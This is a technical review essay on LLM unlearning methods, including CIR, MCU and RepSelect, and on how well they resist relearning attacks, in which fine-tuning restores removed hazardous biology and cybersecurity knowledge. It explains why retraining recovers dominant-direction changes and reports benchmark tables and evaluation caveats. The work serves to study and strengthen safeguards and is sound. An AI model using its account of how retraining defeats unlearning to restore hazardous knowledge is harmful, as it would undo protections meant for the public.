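In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated why retraining restores unlearned knowledge. They computed the principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's MLP outputs on the forget set, then measured how far unlearning moved the activations along each component and what share of that movement retraining undid. Gradient ascent moved the activations mostly along the dominant components. Retraining often undid more than 90% of the movement along these components, but much less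 along the minor ones. NPO, RMU and other losses gave the same pattern.

The first finding is not very surprising. Shrinking every activation by a tenth would also move the dominant components furthest, simply because they are the largest. The difference in recovery is more informative, and Xiao and colleagues summarise it in a formula:

recovery = 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

Here σ² is the variance along a direction, T is the number of retraining steps, and c is a constant that includes the learning rate. The same form can be derived from loss curvature. Suppose the original weights minimise the retraining loss and unlearning has moved them some distance along one direction. Each step of gradient descent then removes a fixed fraction of that distance, and this fraction is proportional to the curvature. In the K-FAC approximation, curvature grows with input energy, so directions with high input energy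 recover fastest.

If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, retraining that restores 99% of the change along the dominant direction restores about 4.5% along the minor one. If x is cσ²T along the minor direction, then exp(−100x) = 0.01, so x is about 0.046 and the fraction restored along the minor direction is 1 − exp(−0.046).

But the formula describes only how fast a direction is restored. After 100 times as many steps, the minor direction would be 99% restored too, and a higher learning rate has the same effect as more steps. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports results consistent with this. Some well-known unlearning methods slowed relearning of the biology questions, but only at low learning rates, and none prevented it once the researchers tried a wide enough range of rates.

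Xiao and colleagues therefore also argue that retraining on other facts can't reconstruct the details stored in minor components, however long the retraining lasts. Dominant components represent things that many texts share, so the retraining examples all push the model in the same direction along them. Minor components represent details of single examples, so the pushes along them largely cancel out. Xiao and colleagues assume that the examples agree more along dominant components, and do not measure this directly.

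The three-dimensional example shows how this could work. A plain gradient step that removes fact A changes the output on fact B 99% as much as the output on A, because the two facts share a large coordinate. Retraining on B then repairs B and also brings A back to within 2% of where it started. If the step uses only A's own coordinate, the output on B doesn't change, so retraining on B has nothing to correct and A stays forgotten.

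The protection is weaker when both facts have been unlearned, as in a relearning test. Suppose the model has unlearned A and B, each through its own coordinate, and both need the same change in output. Retraining on B works mainly through the shared coordinate, so it also raises the output on A by 99% of the required amount. The earlier change along A's own coordinate is still in the weights, but the retraining cancels almost all of its effect. This happens only to the extent that the two facts need similar outputs, so a lasting method has to account for the output side of the update as well as the input side.

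### Removing the shared part of an update

One way to limit damage is to protect the retain set. KUDA projects the unlearning gradient onto an approximate null space of the retain set's activations, as AlphaEdit does for edits. Fang and colleagues report that general performance fell by only 1.7% to 3.1% on two benchmarks. The methods below instead start from the forget set and remove what its examples have in common.

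Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, came to this approach after trying to filter individual weights. They computed the update for unlearning that Paris is the capital of France and used the update for Italy's capital to predict which parts would harm other facts. They wanted the update to carry over to a rephrased version of the Paris fact but not to the capital of Spain. The harm to the Spanish fact was 33% of the useful effect when they filtered out single weights, and 5% when they filtered out whole rows and columns. This makes sense because each token's update is the product of an output gradient and an activation, so a shared coordinate in either vector affects a whole row or column.

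Rows and columns are still crude, since one coordinate can take part in many features. CIR therefore removes principal components:

1. Run the forget set through the model. For each MLP matrix, record the activations that enter it and the gradients with respect to its output.
2. Compute the mean and the leading principal components of both sets of vectors.
3. Before each update, remove from every activation the part along the mean and then the parts along the top 24 components. Do the same to the gradients with their own mean and top 36 components.
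4. Multiply the remaining vectors to form the update.
5. Recompute the components after each pass through the data, because they drift.

Sondej and Yang combined CIR with a loss called MLP breaking, which pushes each MLP's output on the forget set towards being orthogonal to its original output. They tested the method on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology (WMDP-Bio) and cybersecurity (WMDP-Cyber). They stopped unlearning with CIR once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed competing methods a rise of 3%. CIR still lowered accuracy after retraining at least 30 times as much as the best competitor. Such ratios can exaggerate the difference because the competitors had almost no effect. When they were also held to the 0.1% limit, none lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

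The damage limit is small because, in 50 runs, retraining never raised accuracy above the level it had when the damage passed 0.1%. Retraining did reverse most of the forgetting that happened after that point. If this holds more widely, the damage and the return of knowledge have a common cause, since an update that disturbs shared features harms performance on other text and gives retraining something to repair. Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% figure by trial and error, so other models and data may need a different one.

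Xiao and colleagues' Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) changes the loss instead of the update. With RMU, for example, MCU removes the mean and the leading components from the current activation before measuring the distance to the random target, so changes along those components no longer reduce the loss. The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Cyber after retraining. The original model scored 57.6%, and guessing would give 25%.

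| Loss | Alone | With MCU | With CIR | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 54.6% | 53.9% | 50.5% | 43.3% |
| MLP breaking | 55.8% | 52.0% | 37.2% | 31.6% |

MCU adds little by itself. Judging by the gradient formula, this is probably because a new loss changes the output gradients but leaves the large shared part of the activations, so the spillover in the three-dimensional example would still be 0.99. CIR filters both vectors, and it limited the damage far better in these experiments. RMU raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 21%, while RMU with CIR raised it by 0.6%. MCU did more on a set of questions about the dates of historical events, where adding it to RMU lowered accuracy after retraining from 64.3% to 54.9%, though the model's MMLU score also fell, from 56.8% to 52.0%.

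Xiao and colleagues tested whether it matters which directions are removed. Using MLP breaking with CIR, they removed equal numbers of leading, middle or random directions from the loss, and only removing the leading ones made a clear difference. On WMDP-Cyber, accuracy after retraining was 31.6% with the leading directions removed, compared with 36.9% for the middle ones, 37.6% for random ones and 37.2% for CIR alone.

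The same test on WMDP-Bio is harder to interpret. The scores were 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%, but the "leading" set included the mean and the other two did not. When Xiao and colleagues removed the leading components without the mean, accuracy after retraining rose to 35.4%, worse than the 29.7% with CIR alone. Accuracy also varied with the number of directions removed, at 36.7% with two and 24.3% with four, so differences of a few points on this data set may be mostly noise. On WMDP-Cyber, an older technique that looks for solutions where the loss is flat was a better addition to CIR than MCU, giving 28.5%.

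### Damping the top directions

RepSelect, which Sondej and colleagues published in 2026, weakens the dominant directions and uses the weight gradient to find them. It first trains a LoRA adapter on the forget set for one pass, so that the unwanted behaviour shows up clearly. It then adds up the gradient of each MLP matrix over the whole forget set, computes its 512 strongest singular directions, and divides the part of the gradient along each by its singular value. With λᵢ for the singular values and λ_min for the smallest of the 512, an activation a becomes

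a′ = a − Σᵢ (1 − λ_min/λᵢ)(a·vᵢ)vᵢ

The weakest of the 512 directions and everything outside the 512 stay unchanged. RepSelect treats the output side the same way, then changes the weights in a single step and discards the adapter.

Suppose we damp a gradient by dividing it by its own singular values, which are 10, 2 and 1. Dividing on one side makes all three equal to 1, which is what Muon does. Dividing on both sides gives 0.1, 0.5 and 1, so the strongest direction becomes the weakest.

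Sondej and colleagues used this version in their main experiments, but they now recommend another, which takes the singular directions from the gradient on the retain set and divides by the squares of the singular values. To see why, look for the update that raises the forget loss most for a fixed effect on the retain set. With the K-FAC approximation, that effect is proportional to tr(GΔWAΔWᵀ), where A and G are the second-moment matrices of the retain set's activations and output gradients. Setting the derivative to zero gives, up to a constant,

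ΔW = G⁻¹MA⁻¹

where M is the gradient that raises the forget loss. The squared singular values of the retain gradient approximate the leading eigenvalues of A and G, so dividing by them on both sides applies this formula within the top 512 directions. For a single fact with key k, the input side is A⁻¹k, the same inverse second-moment weighting that ROME uses. The difference is that ROME writes in a new answer, and RepSelect only pushes away from the old one.

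In the three-dimensional example, C = diag(100, 1, 1), so the singular values are proportional to 10, 1 and 1. The plain gradient's spillover onto B is 0.99. Dividing A's activation, (10, 1, 0), by the singular values gives (1, 1, 0) and lowers the spillover only to 0.91, so this version barely helps when it acts on one side only. Dividing by their squares, which is full inverse weighting, lowers it to 0.5. In the experiments, dividing by the squared values from the retain set was best or close to best on every combination of model and data. On facts about famous people in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probability of the right answer after retraining was 23.8%, compared with 37.5% when the squared values came from the forget set.

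### What RepSelect achieved

The main comparison covered three models and five data sets. Two of the data sets contained hazardous knowledge from WMDP, one contained facts about famous people, and two concerned the tendencies to give advice on animal abuse and to flatter the user. Every method stopped once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had moved by a fixed amount (a KL divergence of 0.01). In all 15 combinations, the drop in the answer's probability that remained after retraining was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best of five older methods.

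The figures for WMDP-Bio in Llama-3.1-8B show where the advantage comes from. They give the average probability of each token of the right answer.

| Model | Before retraining | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 16.0% | 16.8% |
| NPO | 13.7% | 14.8% |
| RepSelect | 2.0% | 3.8% |

Retraining raised the probability by 1.1 points after NPO and by 1.8 points after RepSelect. NPO did badly mainly because it reached the damage limit before it had removed much. RepSelect does better on hazardous knowledge largely because it can remove more without harming other text.

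With tendencies, the bigger problem was keeping them from returning. On animal abuse, several older methods matched RepSelect at first, but retraining undid nearly all of their effect. It also undid much of RepSelect's effect, raising the probability of a harmful answer in the Llama model from 12.8% to 17.8%. Sondej and Yang had predicted that tendencies would be difficult, because they depend on features that are common across texts, which their approach protects. In an online discussion of *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on earlier experiments, a commenter objected that "unlearning" is a misleading name for training a model to do less of something, and the authors agreed that the term could mislead.

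Sondej and colleagues also tested other ways the knowledge might return. Neither rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits nor retraining on ordinary biology pages brought it back. Tests adapted to RepSelect's own mechanism recovered less than standard retraining. When the prompt included five solved questions, the NPO model scored 51.1% on WMDP-Bio, nearly the same as the original model's 51.7%, while the RepSelect model scored 0.1%.

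That last score, near zero, is probably lower than a model that had never learned the facts would get, because such a model would still give the right option some probability by guessing. This suggests that the edit also disrupted how the model responds to questions of this kind.

### Are the minor directions specific to the forget set?

RepSelect's explanation is that older methods make their changes in the directions that retraining restores. Sondej and colleagues took the part of each update that lay within the leading components of the forget set's activations, about 400 in similar measurements, and measured how much of that part fell in the top 50. The share was 33% to 41% for the older methods, 34% for retraining and about 6% for RepSelect. An update spread evenly over 400 components would have 12.5% in the top 50.

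Unlearning and retraining do overlap, but this doesn't prove that forgetting in other directions must last. Sondej and colleagues prove that if retraining follows the forget gradient, only a small part of it can overlap with an update confined to the minor directions. Their proof limits the overlap between two weight changes. Retraining could still restore an answer through the shared directions without undoing the earlier change, as in the case where the model had unlearned both A and B. The tests after retraining are therefore stronger evidence of lasting forgetting than the proof is.

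The paper's measurements suggest that the top directions are at least somewhat specific to the forget set, although the paper also states that they are not specific to it at all. The table shows how much of the variance each group of components accounted for on hazardous biology and on ordinary biology pages, at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Components | Forget set | Retain set | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
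| 1–10 | 19.3% | 4.5% | 4.3 |
| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 2.6 |
| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 2.2 |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 1.8 |
| 300–400 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 1.4 |

A high ratio means that the forget set uses a direction more than the retain set does, so the top ten are the most specific to the forget set. (The main text also reports that the top 50 components hold 36.4% of the retain set's variance, which can't be right if the top 100 hold 14.4%, as they do here.) Consistent with this pattern, forget texts in three other models activated the strongest components more than retain texts did, and retain texts activated the weakest ones more.

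This undermines the description but not the method, because damage depends on how strongly the retain set uses a direction, and each of the top ten carries about 12 times as much retain variance as one of the last hundred. We can estimate the consequences from the table if we treat the directions in each row as equal and consider only the input side. Within these 400 directions, the top ten account for about 30% of a plain gradient update's effect on the forget set, but about 69% of its squared effect on the retain set. With inverse weighting, they account for about 6% of both. A plain gradient therefore relies far too heavily on the top directions, even though they are the most specific.

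To interpret the forget set's components, Sondej and colleagues applied the logit lens to them in a 3-billion-parameter Llama. Several strong components gave words such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks", though one gave "the", "a" and "in". The weak ones gave fragments with no clear theme. They then listed the forget sentences that scored highest on each component. The sentences for strong components covered broad subjects, such as anthrax, while those for weak components made narrow statements, which Sondej and colleagues take as a sign that the weak directions are specific to the forget set.

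The examples don't quite support that. One weak component in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model responded most to a Soviet programme's name, the virus that causes Lassa fever, and the fact that the whooping cough pathogen is a bacterium. These have little in common, and the last is standard textbook material. A weak component is a direction that contributes a little to many unrelated facts, not a place where one fact is stored. The selectivity must come from the forget examples, whose gradient picks out a particular combination of many weak directions.

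Other rare facts may use similar combinations. When Merullo and colleagues deleted low-curvature directions, recall of facts from memory declined far more than logic did, so predictions on Wikipedia text may not be sensitive to the damage from this kind of edit. At the standard limit, RepSelect hardly changed MMLU scores (64.0% before and 63.8% after in Llama). But when Sondej and colleagues relaxed the limit thirtyfold, the MMLU score after RepSelect fell to 49.4%, while scores after the older methods stayed between 68% and 72%, close to the original 71.3% in that evaluation. For the same change in predictions on Wikipedia text, RepSelect therefore lowered MMLU scores much more than the older methods did. A better check would test the model on rare facts that it should keep and that are closely related to the forget set.

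### Tests by other groups

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from the people who developed them. CIR has the best outside support. Xiao and colleagues, a separate group, found that it made unlearning with both RMU and MLP breaking more durable on all three of their data sets. However, they used Sondej and Yang's selection of WMDP questions and a similar procedure, so this is a replication under nearly the same conditions. MCU and RepSelect don't seem to have been tested by outside groups yet, and neither paper compares the two.

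*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) independently tested older methods by retraining 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the hazardous questions. Some others regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general abilities. A low score after retraining is therefore meaningful only if the model still works well on everything else. The models in the CIR and RepSelect experiments did, by the measures used there.

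How much knowledge returns also depends on the retraining procedure. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that with plain gradient descent no method's forgotten content returned, so the test could not distinguish between the methods. Another optimiser ruined every model. The retraining data also changed how much came back, and some models looked robust with one mixture but not with another. The recovery formula assumes plain gradient descent. Adam and Muon give weak directions more weight, so the gap between 99% and 4.5% may not hold for them. Sondej and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until recovery levelled off within ten passes through the data, and Xiao and colleagues retrained for up to 100 passes and reported the peak, so slow recovery alone does not explain their results. But neither study varied the retraining as widely as the results in *Distance Is Not Enough* suggest is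 necessary.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) also found that reducing the influence of the strongest directions can help. In *Spectral Unlearning*, they kept the usual losses but replaced Adam with Muon and two related optimisers, and they report that less knowledge returned after retraining. On a combined score for forgetting, privacy and usefulness, NPO in a 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.54 with AdamW and 0.67 with Muon when 5% of the data had to be forgotten. A model retrained without that data scored 0.72. With 10% to forget, both optimisers scored 0.69, and with RMU, Muon did slightly worse than AdamW. The test used made-up facts that the models had learned through fine-tuning. Sondej and colleagues avoided such data because knowledge added this way may be easier to remove permanently than knowledge from pretraining.

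All these models are small by current standards. The largest, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, has 15.7 billion parameters and uses 2.4 billion of them for each token. The forget sets are small too. The RepSelect experiments used 189 questions on biology and 298 on cybersecurity. Sondej and Yang expect that making a model safe in either field would require removing orders of magnitude more facts. Each additional fact has its own combination of weak directions, and as an update covers more of these combinations, it becomes harder to avoid the ones that other knowledge depends on.
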